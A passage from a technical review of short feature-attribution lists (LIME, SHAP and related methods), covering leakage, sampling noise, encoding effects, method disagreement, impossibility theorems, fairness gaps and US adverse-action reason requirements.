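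If we use the invented model's own outputs instead of an evaluation model's, the value function v on the invented record is −0.09 for A, B, C and 0 for A, C, D, so it is higher for the right list. But the SHAP-KL scores are 0.37 for A, 0.37 for B, 0.22 for C and −0.26 for D, so the top three are again A, B and C. Shapley's formula averages over lists of every size, and adding D to most of the small ones moves the output further from 0.75. For example, adding D to an empty record lowers the probability from 0.20 to 0.05. D helps only when C and a blood-pressure unit are already present.

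Ranking the SHAP-KL scores by absolute value would select A, B and D, which is the worst list in the table. To benefit from the value function at k = 3, a tester has to search for the set of three with the highest v. Jethani and colleagues describe a similar gap. They prove that the best possible method for their benchmark is distribution-aware, but note that SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL don't optimize the benchmark directly.

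The 2023 experiments used three clinical datasets and models typical of the time. The tasks were to detect a heart-conduction fault in electrocardiograms, grade diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, and predict from discharge summaries whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days. On all three datasets, when seven class-dependent methods were used to explain the true label, many selected subsets of the input that predicted that label better than the full input did.

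SHAP-KL also rose slightly above the full-input line on the discharge summaries, as did FastSHAP-KL on the retinal photographs. Lemma 2 rules out leakage as the cause, so these small excesses come from error in the evaluation model. The class-dependent methods exceeded the line by more, which suggests that leakage explains most of their advantage.

The results are less clear when the methods explain the predicted class. The benchmark keeps increasingly large shares of the highest-scoring units, runs the evaluation model on each share, and averages the log-probability of the true outcome. Values closer to zero are better.

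| Method | Electrocardiograms | Retinal photographs | Discharge summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP-KL | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |
| FastSHAP-KL | −0.075 | −1.400 | −0.634 |
| LIME | −0.095 | −1.594 | −0.614 |
| SHAP | −0.097 | −1.598 | −0.615 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.128 | −1.443 | −0.635 |

SHAP-KL clearly beats LIME and SHAP only on the electrocardiograms, where Grad-CAM, a class-dependent gradient method for images, does about as well (−0.069). On the other two datasets, the confidence intervals of SHAP-KL, LIME and SHAP overlap. The benchmark also averages over all list lengths and uses the outcomes, so it doesn't measure how far a list of three or five items would overstate the installed model's probability. The argument for checking the whole distribution is convincing, but these results only modestly support using SHAP-KL to do it.

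### Stricter definitions of leakage

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, look for leakage in the act of selection itself. Let x_S be the values of the selected units. A selector has no label leakage if

$$p(y\mid x_S)=p(y\mid x_S,\ S\text{ selected})$$

for every possible selection. In other words, learning that the selector chose these units must not change the probability of the outcome beyond what their values already imply. Feature leakage is the same idea applied to the hidden units. It occurs when the choice of S gives information about values that are not on the list.

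They illustrate both with two coin flips, each scored 0 or 1, and a label equal to their sum:

| First flip | Second flip | What the selector shows | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | first flip = 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | second flip = 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | second flip = 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | nothing | 0 |

Each display corresponds to exactly one label, so a predictor that has learned the code is always right, even though the selector hides 62.5 per cent of the values. Without a code, nobody could know the sum from a single flip. Oosterhuis and colleagues cite an earlier demonstration with images of handwritten digits, where a selector and a predictor trained together kept their accuracy with one pixel per image because the pixel's position encoded the digit.

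A post-hoc list can leak in this sense without any training. In the hospital described earlier, 60 per cent of patients with high lactate also have low blood pressure, and the risk given high lactate is 0.70. This example again leaves D out of the record, and it assumes that the invented model's probabilities match the actual death rates. SHAP at k = 1 lists C only when neither A nor B is present, because otherwise a blood-pressure unit scores higher. High lactate by itself implies a risk of 0.70, but a reader who knows when SHAP lists C can infer that the blood pressure was not low and that the risk is 0.40.

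This explanation satisfies Lemma 2 of Jethani and colleagues, because SHAP never used the outcome, but fails both later definitions. The information it leaks is true and fairly useful, so for post-hoc explanations, leakage in the stricter sense doesn't make a list false. But it can lead anyone who trains a second model on the lists, or judges them by how well they predict outcomes, to credit the listed values with information that came from the choice of which values to list.

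Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector avoids both kinds of leakage exactly when the chance of selecting a set depends only on the values in that set. Their method, SUWR (sequential unmasking without reversion), satisfies this condition by revealing units in rounds. Each round uses only the values revealed so far, and the selector can't hide a unit again. The rule for choosing the first unit must therefore be the same for every patient. This is workable for a new model built to predict from few measurements, but harder to adopt for an auditor who has to explain a finished model, because LIME, SHAP and the search methods all examine the complete record before they choose.

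### Higher certainty from a few words

A real classifier's confidence also rose on Delaunay's triage notes. LIME and both versions of KernelSHAP had negative sufficiency under deletion on both questions, so there are six results to explain.

Delaunay suggests that neutral filler and distracting sentences dilute the model's certainty. Overconfidence of the kind in Lemma 3 would produce the same negative numbers. The methods choose words that support the predicted class, so they may omit words that counted against it.

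The notes favour dilution to some extent. A program assembled each one from the patient's details, one or two clinical signs of the correct urgency level, and two neutral sentences about the patient's history. A third of the notes also contain an alarming but irrelevant sentence, such as one about a relative insisting that the patient be seen first. These sentences could count as evidence against "non-urgent", but their words had average scores of about zero or slightly below.

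Results with a different absence operator also suggest that missing counter-evidence wasn't the whole cause. When mask symbols replaced the omitted words, four of the six negative results became positive, and the other two shrank to −0.009 and −0.028. Masking hides counter-evidence just as deletion does, so the effect should have survived if that were the only cause. Part of it probably came from how short the remaining text was. The test isn't decisive, because mask symbols lower this classifier's probabilities even when they replace unimportant words.

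Putting the omitted words back one at a time would better distinguish the two explanations. If two or three words caused most of the fall in probability, they would be counter-evidence that the list should have included. If every word lowered the probability a little, dilution would be the better description.

Either way, the list makes an already overconfident classifier look more confident than it was. On 300 triage notes, the classifier gave its chosen answer to the three-option question an average probability of 0.78, but only 64 per cent of those answers were correct.

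### Sampling noise near the last place on the list

Two runs of the same method on the same record can produce different lists. LIME draws its subsets at random, so some variation is inevitable. Knab and colleagues name this instability as one of five common problems with LIME, and point out that readers can't tell whether the model or the explanation method causes it.

KernelSHAP's formula is deterministic, but its software often relies on random sampling. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* (Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi, 2021) explains that the official implementation evaluated at most 2M + 2¹¹ subsets by default, where M is the number of units. With up to 11 units, that covers every subset, so the result is exact. For the 44 units in the hospital study, the default would be 2,136 subsets out of about 17.6 trillion, so KernelSHAP would have to sample.

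Noise changes the list only if it reverses the order of a unit on the list and one just outside it. In the original three-unit record, with each unit present half the time, LIME's exact scores are 0.25 for A and B and 0.20 for C, so the correct list at k = 2 is A and B. The linear fit is off by 0.125 on every output, which gives each score a standard error of about 0.25/√n after n equally weighted samples.

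| Samples | Standard error of the gap between A and C | Chance that C replaces A or B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.050 | about 25% |
| 200 | 0.025 | about 4% |
| 800 | 0.013 | less than 0.01% |

The number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so if the scores were 0.21 and 0.20 instead, the same reliability would take about 25 times as many. If A and B tie exactly, they remain equally likely to appear at k = 1, however long LIME runs. This instability does not affect fidelity, since either unit alone gives 0.70.

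Stability and fidelity can conflict. At k = 2, the "wrong" list, A and C, reproduces the prediction better than the list LIME settles on.

Testers can measure this noise by running the method several times on the same record and comparing the results. Amparore and colleagues call their version of this measure reiteration similarity. A common alternative is to add samples until the scores stop changing much. But a small overall change can still swap two units near rank k, so it is safer to check whether the list itself has stopped changing.

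Some methods attach a stated probability to the result. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) introduces tests for existing rankings, as well as sampling methods that return the correct top k with a probability above 1 − α. The sampling methods include StableSHAP and SPRT-SHAP for Shapley values and an adjusted version of S-LIME. They concentrate on pairs of features whose order is still unclear and recalculate how many samples those pairs need. A demonstration on census data used α = 0.1 and k = 5, so at least 90 per cent of repeated runs should return the same five features.

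"Correct" here means the list the same method would produce with unlimited sampling. For the invented patient, such a guarantee would certify A and B as LIME's top two, even though their error is 0.20. At α = 0.1, as many as one in ten explanations might also show the wrong set, which matters to an auditor with thousands of records.

### Neighbourhood width and correlated evidence

Running the model more times reduces sampling noise, but not the differences caused by the method's settings. LIME would still rank A, B and C differently with a wide kernel than with a narrow one, however many samples it used.

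The default width can change the list even when the user changes no settings. Amparore and colleagues give LIME's default for tables as 0.75√M, which is 1.30 for the three invented units. If every subset enters the fit once, A and B each score 0.18 and C ranks first with 0.20. Adding two columns that the model ignores leaves the prediction unchanged but raises the default width to 1.68. The new columns score zero, but A and B now score 0.206 each and C falls to third place.

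Some settings have smaller effects. The log-odds version of KernelSHAP needs a small constant to keep the log-odds finite when a probability is 0 or 1. Delaunay varied this constant from 0.001 to 0.00001, and the top five words never changed. An auditor has to test a setting to find out whether it matters.

Correlated units cause a different kind of instability. Suppose staff copy the low blood-pressure reading into another note, and the model treats all the copies as one fact. With m copies, each has a Shapley value of 0.50/m, so two copies score 0.25 each, but three score 0.17 each and fall below C. At k = 1, SHAP then displays the lactate instead of the blood pressure, and the model's decision on the displayed unit changes from high to low risk, although nothing about the patient has changed. Grouping the copies into one evidence unit before scoring prevents this.

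Correlation can also put a unit on the list that the model doesn't use. Take a simpler model whose probability is 0.20, plus 0.50 if blood pressure is low, and treat the reading and the note as one unit. This model ignores lactate. In the same hospital, where 10 per cent of all patients have low pressure but 60 per cent of those with high lactate do, the results for a patient with both findings depend on how the tester fills the gaps:

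| Hidden values come from | Model's average output with only lactate visible | Shapley value of blood pressure | Shapley value of lactate |
|---|---|---|---|
| random patients | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0 |
| patients who match on the visible unit | 0.50 | 0.325 | 0.125 |

When matching patients are used, lactate gets some of the credit because it makes low blood pressure more likely, and a million more samples would not bring its score to zero.

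### The encoding of age and race

Software often groups or recodes values before the model receives them. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects the apparent importance of age and race. They trained XGBoost tree ensembles on US census data from Virginia to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 (46,144 people) and whether a person had public health insurance (25,524 people).

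Age was the most important feature for one person when the explainer received the exact age. It fell to fifth place after Hwang and colleagues grouped ages into 12 ranges of equal width and used the median age within each range, although the classifier and the explainer stayed the same. They illustrate the likely reason with a loan applicant aged 30 among mostly older applicants. An age of 30 is unusual in that group, but "under 50" is typical, so replacing "under 50" with other applicants' values makes less difference.

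Their largest shifts come from experiments in which they also retrained the model on the grouped ages. Age moved by up to 20 places for some people, and where it had ranked first, it often fell by three to five. (There are more places than original features because the software gives each category, such as each occupation, its own column.) Some of the change may occur because the retrained model really uses age less, so these figures are weaker evidence against SHAP than the fall from first to fifth place with a fixed model.

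In separate experiments, Hwang and colleagues kept the model fixed and tried to hide its use of age. They imagined a company that gives an auditor the prepared data and lets the auditor query the model. They then searched for the age-group boundaries that pushed age furthest down SHAP's ranking while keeping the explanations consistent with the model's original decisions at least as often as equal-width groups did.

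It usually lowered the importance of age more than equal-width groups did. With two age groups, the scores still added up to the original decision for 88.6 per cent of people on the income task and 94.4 per cent on the insurance task. Merging categories of race was harder to detect. On the insurance task, combining White and Black people into one category brought the importance of race close to zero, while 98 per cent of explanations still matched the original decision.

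When the explainer rounds a person's age, the model receives a different input, and the explanation describes the rounding and the model together. These results therefore don't show that SHAP produces two explanations of exactly the same computation. An auditor who had the raw ages could run the model on them and compare the outputs. The danger is greater for an auditor who receives only the prepared data, as in the scenario Hwang and colleagues describe.

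Using a separate column for each category causes problems even when nobody intends to deceive. In another of their examples, a model receives the columns "smoker = yes" and "smoker = no". An explanation could give a non-smoker high scores for both, so one fact would fill two places on a list of three. Hwang and colleagues measured the total effect of race by adding up the scores of all its columns. Anyone making a short list should likewise add up the column scores for each feature before ranking the features.

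### How often methods disagree

To compare lists from different methods or runs, testers often use top-k overlap, the share of places that two lists fill with the same units:

$$\text{overlap}(E_a,E_b,k)=\frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a)\cap\text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, call this feature agreement. They also define stricter versions that count a shared unit only if it has the same rank, the same sign, or both.

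Overlap measures how similar two lists are, not how faithful they are. With D in the record, the lists (A, B, C) and (A, C, D) overlap by two thirds but give probabilities of 0.90 and 0.75. On the original record, (A, C) and (B, C) overlap by half but both give 0.90. Random lists also overlap, by k/M on average. If a table has seven columns and k is 5, two random lists share 71 per cent of their entries on average and can't share less than 60 per cent.

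Krishna and colleagues first interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanations at work. Twenty-two said they almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. Twenty-one considered the set of top features the most critical information, and they typically looked at the top five to ten. Twenty-four thought that scores from different methods were not directly comparable, so they judged disagreement by the features, their order and their signs.

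The researchers then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on COMPAS (criminal defendants, seven features), German Credit (loan applicants, 20 features), news articles and photographs. They increased the number of samples until the scores settled, or used many more than earlier work recommended. For COMPAS they ran all 128 subsets of the features, so KernelSHAP's values were exact. Sampling noise therefore explains little of what they found.

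On news text with k = 11, about a quarter of an average sentence, most pairs of methods had the same word at the same rank in fewer than 10 per cent of the places. Overlap regardless of rank was higher, reaching 0.61 for plain gradients and input times gradient, one of the better pairs. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit than on COMPAS, and similar or stronger for neural networks compared with logistic regression. More features give the methods more ways to differ, so the comparison between datasets partly reflects how many features each has.

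On tabular data, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and input times gradient agreed with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. This split would be expected from their formulas, since only the second pair multiplies the gradients by the input or by its distance from a baseline.

On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had an overlap of 0.95 when both scored the same large image regions. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels, had a rank correlation of only 0.001. The two comparisons used different methods as well as different units, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The results are still a reason to compare methods on the units that readers will see.

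In a final study, 25 researchers and practitioners compared pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions and judged 68 per cent of the pairs to disagree mostly or completely, though the pairs had been chosen to cover different levels of agreement. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP in 66.7 per cent of the cases where it was an option, and input times gradient in 7.0 per cent. Common reasons were a method's theory or recency (33 per cent), a better match with intuition (32 per cent) and the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23 per cent).

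Krishna and colleagues report that 86 per cent of responses relied on arbitrary rules of thumb or gave no way to resolve such disagreements. That figure appears to come from the 14 participants who had met the problem in their own work, so it represents about 12 people. The sample is small, but the answers are plausible because people easily mistake a convincing list for a faithful one. Only two of the 14 proposed using a measure such as fidelity.

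## What an auditor can conclude from a short list

If the model gives the same decision and probability when it is shown only the listed units, an auditor can conclude that those units are enough for this record, given the method used to fill in the rest. Most audit questions are broader, such as whether a lender's model uses race or whether a hospital's model will treat the next patient the same way. A short list can suggest answers to these questions, but confirming them requires more runs of the model.

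### Does the model use this attribute?

A list of k units leaves out everything else the model uses. In the first invented model, the search for the best pair can return A and C, which omits B even though the model treats A and B identically. SHAP's top two omit C, although deleting C from the full record lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.70.

An attribute can affect many people without appearing on any list. Suppose a lender's model adds 0.03 to the predicted default risk of every applicant over 60, and in every refusal at least four other factors add more than that. A list of four will then never include age, even if it ranks the factors correctly. If 10,000 people over 60 apply, and 5 per cent of them would otherwise fall below the refusal threshold by less than 0.03, age causes 500 refusals.

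Complete scores don't settle the question either, because a unit's effects can cancel out. Suppose a model returns 0.30 for an empty record, 0.50 with only unit M, 0.70 with only unit X, and 0.50 with both. M adds 0.20 if it is added first and subtracts 0.20 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is zero. Yet deleting M from the full record raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.70.

To test directly whether the model uses an attribute, an auditor can change the attribute, keep everything else the same and run the model again. If the output changes for even one record, the model uses the attribute. If it never changes, the auditor can only put an upper limit on how often it would change in other records. For example, if the decision stays the same for all of 1,000 randomly chosen records, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the attribute changes the decision in fewer than about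 3 in 1,000 similar records.

Testing a model by changing one column can create an out-of-distribution record, such as a 25-year-old with 35 years of employment. A model that never receives race may also rely on postcodes that correlate with it, and changing a race column would not reveal that.

### From one record to the next

For a patient whose record holds A, B and C, the findings A and C alone (low blood pressure and high lactate) reproduce the predicted risk of 0.90 exactly. A second patient has the same findings plus normal urine output, which lowers the full-input prediction by 0.15 to 0.75. A and C alone still give 0.90 for this patient, so the list that suffices for the first patient is wrong for the second.

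Different models can also produce the same list. Another model might match the invented one for men but base its predictions for women on the ward code. Every list for a man would be identical under the two models, and accurate under both, so an auditor who examined only men's records could not tell the models apart.

A case from Nnamdi and colleagues shows how easily people read too much into a list. Their model classified a patient as low-risk, and the patient died. A language model given the same record had predicted high risk, citing a score on the Glasgow Coma Scale that stayed between 8 and 10 (a fully conscious person scores 15). They write that the search showed their model did not use this score and relied on stable oxygen levels. But the search selects whole hours, each containing all the vital signs and laboratory values, so a list of eight hours can't show which measurement the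 model used. Changing the coma score in the record and rerunning their model would test the claim directly.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau and co-authors (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied whether attribution scores can support conclusions about a model's behaviour. An auditor might want to decide, for example, whether raising a value near the patient's current one would raise or lower the output. The theorems rest on three assumptions:

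- The method is complete, so its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline output.
- The method is linear, so if a model is the sum of simpler models, its scores are the sums of theirs.
- The model could be any member of a moderately rich class, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy the first two assumptions. Bilodeau and co-authors prove that, under these assumptions, conclusions drawn from the scores can be no better than random guessing. The result covers questions about local behaviour, spurious features (which correlate with the outcome only by accident of the data), and what a person should change to get a different decision.

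If an attribution method satisfies completeness and linearity, an auditor can't infer from a feature's score alone whether a small change in that feature would raise or lower the risk. Suppose risk depends only on lactate, the baseline value is 2 and the patient's value is 6. In one model, the risk rises steadily from 0.20 at 2 to 0.60 at 6, and keeps rising. In another, it rises from 0.20 to 0.80 at a lactate of 5 and then falls, passing 0.60 at 6. Under completeness, lactate's score must be 0.40 in both models. But lowering the patient's lactate slightly would lower the risk in the first model and raise it in the second. Linearity extends the argument to models with several features. A top-k list comes from the same scores, so it can't contain more information than they do.

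The theorems describe the worst case, and SHAP may still support correct conclusions about many real models. They don't cover LIME or plain gradients, whose scores need not add up to the prediction, though this doesn't show that those methods do better. If the auditor knows that the model is linear, the scores determine its behaviour. Most importantly, the theorems concern conclusions drawn from scores alone. Running the model with a lactate of 5.9 would immediately distinguish the two models above. Bilodeau and co-authors similarly recommend defining the question precisely and then evaluating the model repeatedly.

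In their survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) call post-hoc methods "structurally incapable" of certifying procedural fairness, which requires a model to judge people by the same criteria whatever their group. In their example, a model approves two loan applicants who differ only in their group, but it penalizes one more for debt and rewards the other more for income, so an auditor who checked only the outcomes would find nothing wrong.

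The claim that a short list can't certify a model as fair is convincing, because an attribute's absence from the list proves little. A model's owner can also manipulate explanations to hide the model's unfairness. But short lists may still help an auditor find unfairness. If race appears on even one list, the auditor has a lead that a direct test can confirm.

### Tests with a planted answer

Delaunay's planted code words also show how much an auditor can learn about a model's logic when the right answer is known. On the 86 test notes, the smallest of the five classifiers followed the rules only 33.7 per cent of the time, while the other four followed them 88.4 to 96.5 per cent.

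SHAP found the code words almost perfectly, but knowing which words matter doesn't reveal how they combine. Two words each have a Shapley value of 0.50 whether either one alone is enough to raise the probability from 0 to 1 or both are needed. Someone deciding what to delete needs to know which rule applies, because deleting one word changes the answer only if both are needed.

Four runs of the model can distinguish them:

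$$I(A,B)=f(A,B)-f(A)-f(B)+f(\varnothing)$$

The result is negative when the units duplicate each other and positive when each depends on the other for its effect. For the blood-pressure reading and the note that repeats it, the result is 0.70 − 0.70 − 0.70 + 0.20 = −0.50. For digoxin and kidney failure in the second invented model, it is 0.60 − 0.10 − 0.10 + 0.10 = +0.50.

The Shapley interaction index averages this quantity over different sets of other units. Delaunay computed it only among the top-scoring words, which limited the computation to 64 runs per text. A rule counted as recovered if the index identified the right pairs of words with the right sign.

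| Planted rule | Results | Recovered from probabilities | Recovered from log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| either of two words enough | 28 | 82.1% | 100% |
| any of three words enough | 28 | 57.1% | 89.3% |
| both of two words needed | 26 | 100% | 92.0% |

Log-odds are better for detecting redundant words but slightly worse when both words are necessary, because they also magnify meaningless fluctuations near a probability of zero. The sign was right in at least 96 per cent of cases on either scale, so most failures came from identifying the wrong pair.

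Delaunay also tried a less computationally demanding version that removes words only from the complete text, one at a time and then in pairs. It recovered most of the rules with two interchangeable words, but only 3.6 per cent of those with three, on either scale. When any one of three words is enough, removing two leaves the third, so the output doesn't change. An auditor who checks for redundancy by removing pairs will therefore miss evidence that the record contains three times.

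These results are encouraging but limited. Even 28 successes out of 28 are compatible with a failure rate of about 10 per cent. Delaunay says the tables cover every case in which the models followed the rule, but the compliance rates imply many more cases, so the tables probably cover only some. The planted words were also visible units, which makes this the easiest kind of fault to find.

Adebayo and co-authors set a harder test in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained image models to rely on planted artefacts and asked whether explanations would reveal the artefacts to a user who didn't know what to look for. The explanations were ineffective, especially for artefacts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution methods also sometimes pointed to an artefact that the model didn't use. Like the sepia tone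 in the LIME paper, blur is difficult because no single patch of the image contains it.

Nnamdi and colleagues tried to detect a planted fault from the behaviour of their search. They retrained their model with a yes-or-no feature that had an 80 per cent correlation with death in the training data and none in the test data. The search then met its stopping thresholds for 46 per cent of patients, down from 93 per cent with the original model. With the faulty model, the search met them for 55 per cent of patients who had the feature and 37 per cent of those who didn't.

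They conclude that this last difference reveals the source of the bias, but only someone who already suspected the feature would divide the patients that way. An auditor could divide them by every yes-or-no column in turn, but with 100 harmless columns, about five would by chance show a significant difference at the 5 per cent level. The experiment supports using search difficulty as a warning that something is wrong, but it doesn't show that an auditor could find the cause.

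### When the search runs out of budget

Nnamdi and colleagues report a similar warning sign in ordinary use. For high-risk predictions, they counted how often the search reached its limit without meeting the thresholds.

| Dataset | Patient died | Patient survived (false alarm) |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | 7.2% | 30.2% |
| eICU | 0.3% | 7.3% |

One proposal is to set aside predictions for which the search runs out. The benefit is smaller than the ratios between the two columns suggest. Suppose a model raises 1,000 alarms and half are false. At the MIMIC-IV rates, setting these predictions aside removes 151 false alarms and 36 correct ones, so the share of correct alarms rises from 50 to 57 per cent. At the eICU rates, it removes about 37 false alarms and one or two correct ones, so the share rises only to 52 per cent. False alarms are about 26 times as likely to be removed as correct ones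 on eICU and about 4 times as likely on MIMIC-IV, but far more false alarms are removed on MIMIC-IV.

The search may also add little to what the user already knows. One of its thresholds requires a confidence of 0.9, which is harder to reach when the model gives the complete record a probability of 0.60 than when it gives 0.95. When the search runs out, the main reason may be that the model was unsure, which the displayed probability already shows. Comparing correct and false alarms that have the same probability on the complete record would show whether the search adds anything, but Nnamdi and colleagues don't make that comparison.

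### Explanations that fit some groups better than others

An explanation method can be accurate on average but inaccurate for a particular group. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* examines explanations of a logistic regression and a neural network trained on each of four datasets, which cover the incomes of 48,842 people, the bar exam results of 20,427 law students, 21,139 intensive-care patients and 6,150 criminal defendants. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP and two kinds of simple model that imitate the original across a whole dataset.

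They measured fidelity mainly as the share of people for whom the explanation's simple model makes the same decision as the real one. This tests the fit of the surrogate, which can differ from the fidelity of a short list. The results for LIME on the neural networks, in percentage points, are:

| Dataset | Groups compared | Worst group's shortfall from the average | Average gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
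| Income | women, men | 6.9 | 20.6 |
| Bar exam | five racial groups | 21.4 | 12.2 |
| Intensive care | women, men | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending | two racial groups | 0.9 | 2.4 |

For the logistic regressions, no group fell more than 2.0 points below the average. LIME's surrogate is also linear, so it probably matches such models more easily.

A good average can hide a large gap because a small group barely affects it. If fidelity is 95 per cent for nine tenths of applicants and 70 per cent for the rest, the average is still 92.5 per cent. The worst-served group can also be the majority. In the income data, fidelity for the worst group was 6.9 points below the average and 20.6 points below the other group, which is possible only if the worst group makes up about two thirds of the people. In this dataset, that means the men.

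SHAP's gaps were all zero when it used every feature. Its scores add up to the model's output by design, so this test could not have found a gap. When the researchers restricted the number of features, gaps appeared for SHAP and grew for LIME. Auditors therefore most need separate results for each group when the display is short.

Unequal errors can also make a model look fairer than it is. Suppose a model approves 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, while the surrogate used to explain it approves 55 and 50 per cent. An auditor who relied on the surrogate would report a gap of 5 points instead of 20. The same work proves that the change in the gap equals the difference between the surrogate's average errors for the two groups. Here the errors are −5 and +10 points, so the gap shrinks by 15 points.

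Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, used simulations to study how the data and the model affect gaps in explanation quality between groups. The gaps widened when the training data lacked part of a group's normal range, when the link between a feature and the outcome differed between groups, and when the model lacked a relevant feature. These effects were stronger for neural networks than for linear models. A gap in fidelity may therefore point to a problem with the training data that a better explanation method would not fix.

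Attempts to close the gaps in fidelity between groups have had mixed results. Giving more weight to the examples that LIME's surrogate got wrong reduced the gaps on three of the four datasets but did not eliminate them. Making the bar exam model fairer reduced one gap from 7.4 to 0.8 points, but the new model predicted that over 99 per cent of students would pass, and almost any explanation can match those predictions. Auditors also need enough people in each group to measure a gap. With 50 people in a group and 90 per cent agreement, the margin of error is about 8 points either way.

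### The reasons a US lender must give

US law requires lenders to give short lists of reasons. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as amended in 1976, a creditor that refuses credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons in a letter called an adverse action notice. Regulation B sets out the details, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau publishes an official interpretation of it.

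The interpretation doesn't fix the number of reasons, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the notice must include every factor that was a principal reason. A creditor doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, or use a particular method to choose the reasons.

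The Bureau said in 2022 that these duties apply fully to complex algorithms, but withdrew that guidance in 2025. In April 2026, a final rule removed Regulation B's "effects test", under which a neutral practice could count as discrimination because of its results. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the requirement to give accurate reasons remained in force after both changes.

They examine a procedure that Nair and co-authors, researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, proposed for writing these notices. The bank later filed a patent application for it. The procedure has four steps:

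1. Group related columns into factors that a letter can name, such as credit history.
2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Calculate each factor's Shapley value for the log-odds of default, with the reference profile as the baseline.
4. List the k factors with the largest values.

As with integrated gradients, the choice of baseline can change the list. Suppose two factors add separately to an applicant's log-odds of default:

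| | High card balances | Short credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Very strong reference | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| Reference just inside the approval line | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Difference from the very strong reference | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Difference from the marginal reference | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The main reason for refusing an applicant depends on who they are compared with. It is their short credit history when the comparison is with a very strong applicant, but their card balances when it is with someone who only just qualified, because marginal applicants have short histories too.

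Shanklin and colleagues argue that the legal setting favours the marginal reference. In the notice, the lender has to explain why it refused the application instead of approving it, and one purpose of the law is to show applicants where they fell short. One example in the official interpretation also compares applicants with people at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's procedure allows a marginal reference, but its published illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every predictor. Their argument is persuasive, and a lender could adopt the marginal reference without changing anything else.

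The setting gives less guidance about factors that work together. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short history and high card balances raise the log-odds by 4, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley calculation splits the 4 equally, assigning 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the card balances alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either named factor. If the balances were a reporting error, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check them.

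Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would miss redundant faults, as leave-one-out scoring does. Shanklin and colleagues therefore do not specify how to handle interactions between factors.

The sufficiency and dependence tests favor different pairs of factors. If only two factors keep the applicant's values, late payments and inquiries preserve the most log-odds of any pair, 5.5. If the applicant could correct two factors, correcting late payments and card balances would remove the most, 7. The bank's notice better explains what was enough to raise the risk, but the second pair is better advice. The notice is legally meant to help people improve an application or find errors, so lenders should at least check how much correcting the named factors would change the result.

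Lawmakers also wanted the notices to discourage discrimination, because they thought lenders would be less likely to discriminate if they had to explain their decisions. An inaccurate notice could defeat that purpose by giving a harmless reason in place of the real one. But even an accurate notice with four reasons would not reveal that a lender adds 0.03 to the estimated risk of everyone over 60. A regulator would have to test the model to detect that.

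### Choosing what to test, or choosing a readable model

Short lists can make direct testing practical. Suppose an auditor wants to know which pairs of columns interact in a model with 100 columns. Removing each of the 4,950 pairs from 1,000 records takes nearly five million runs. If the same six columns appear repeatedly in the lists, the auditor can start with their 15 pairs, which takes 15,000 runs. Similarly, in LIME's newsgroup example, anyone could test the suspected reliance on message headers by deleting them and measuring the accuracy again.

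A list used this way doesn't have to be complete or even entirely correct, because a wrong lead adds only a few runs. The danger is that an influential feature may be missing from every list, so an auditor should test protected attributes, and likely substitutes such as postcode, even if no list includes them.

Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models*, argues that high-stakes decisions should rely on models that people can read directly, rather than on explanations of black boxes. One of her reasons is that an explanation that doesn't match the model perfectly must be wrong for some inputs. For example, anyone who knows that A or B adds 0.50 and C adds 0.20 in the invented model can work out the effect of every deletion without LIME or SHAP.

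The usual objection to readable models is that they predict less well. Nnamdi and colleagues compared their models with a concept bottleneck model, which bases its prediction on concepts that people have named in advance, in this case 24 yes-or-no clinical concepts from established scoring systems. Its AUROC for hospital death was 0.775, while their full model scored 0.806 and the five-unit lists scored 0.800.

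On a second measure, which gives more weight to false alarms when deaths are rare, the concept model scored 0.349 and the five-unit lists 0.310. That lead is smaller than the standard deviation across the lists' training runs (0.067), so it may be due to chance. One comparison on one hospital's records can't settle the general question, but here readability reduced performance only modestly.

A concept model has drawbacks that AUROC doesn't measure. Experts have to define the concepts in advance, and the step from raw data to concepts may be hard to inspect. If a readable model used more than four factors, a notice based on it would also have to leave some out, but an auditor could look up the rest in the model. A hospital or lender choosing a new system could build a readable model first and measure how much accuracy it loses. An auditor who receives a finished black box can't do this and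 has to rely on direct tests.
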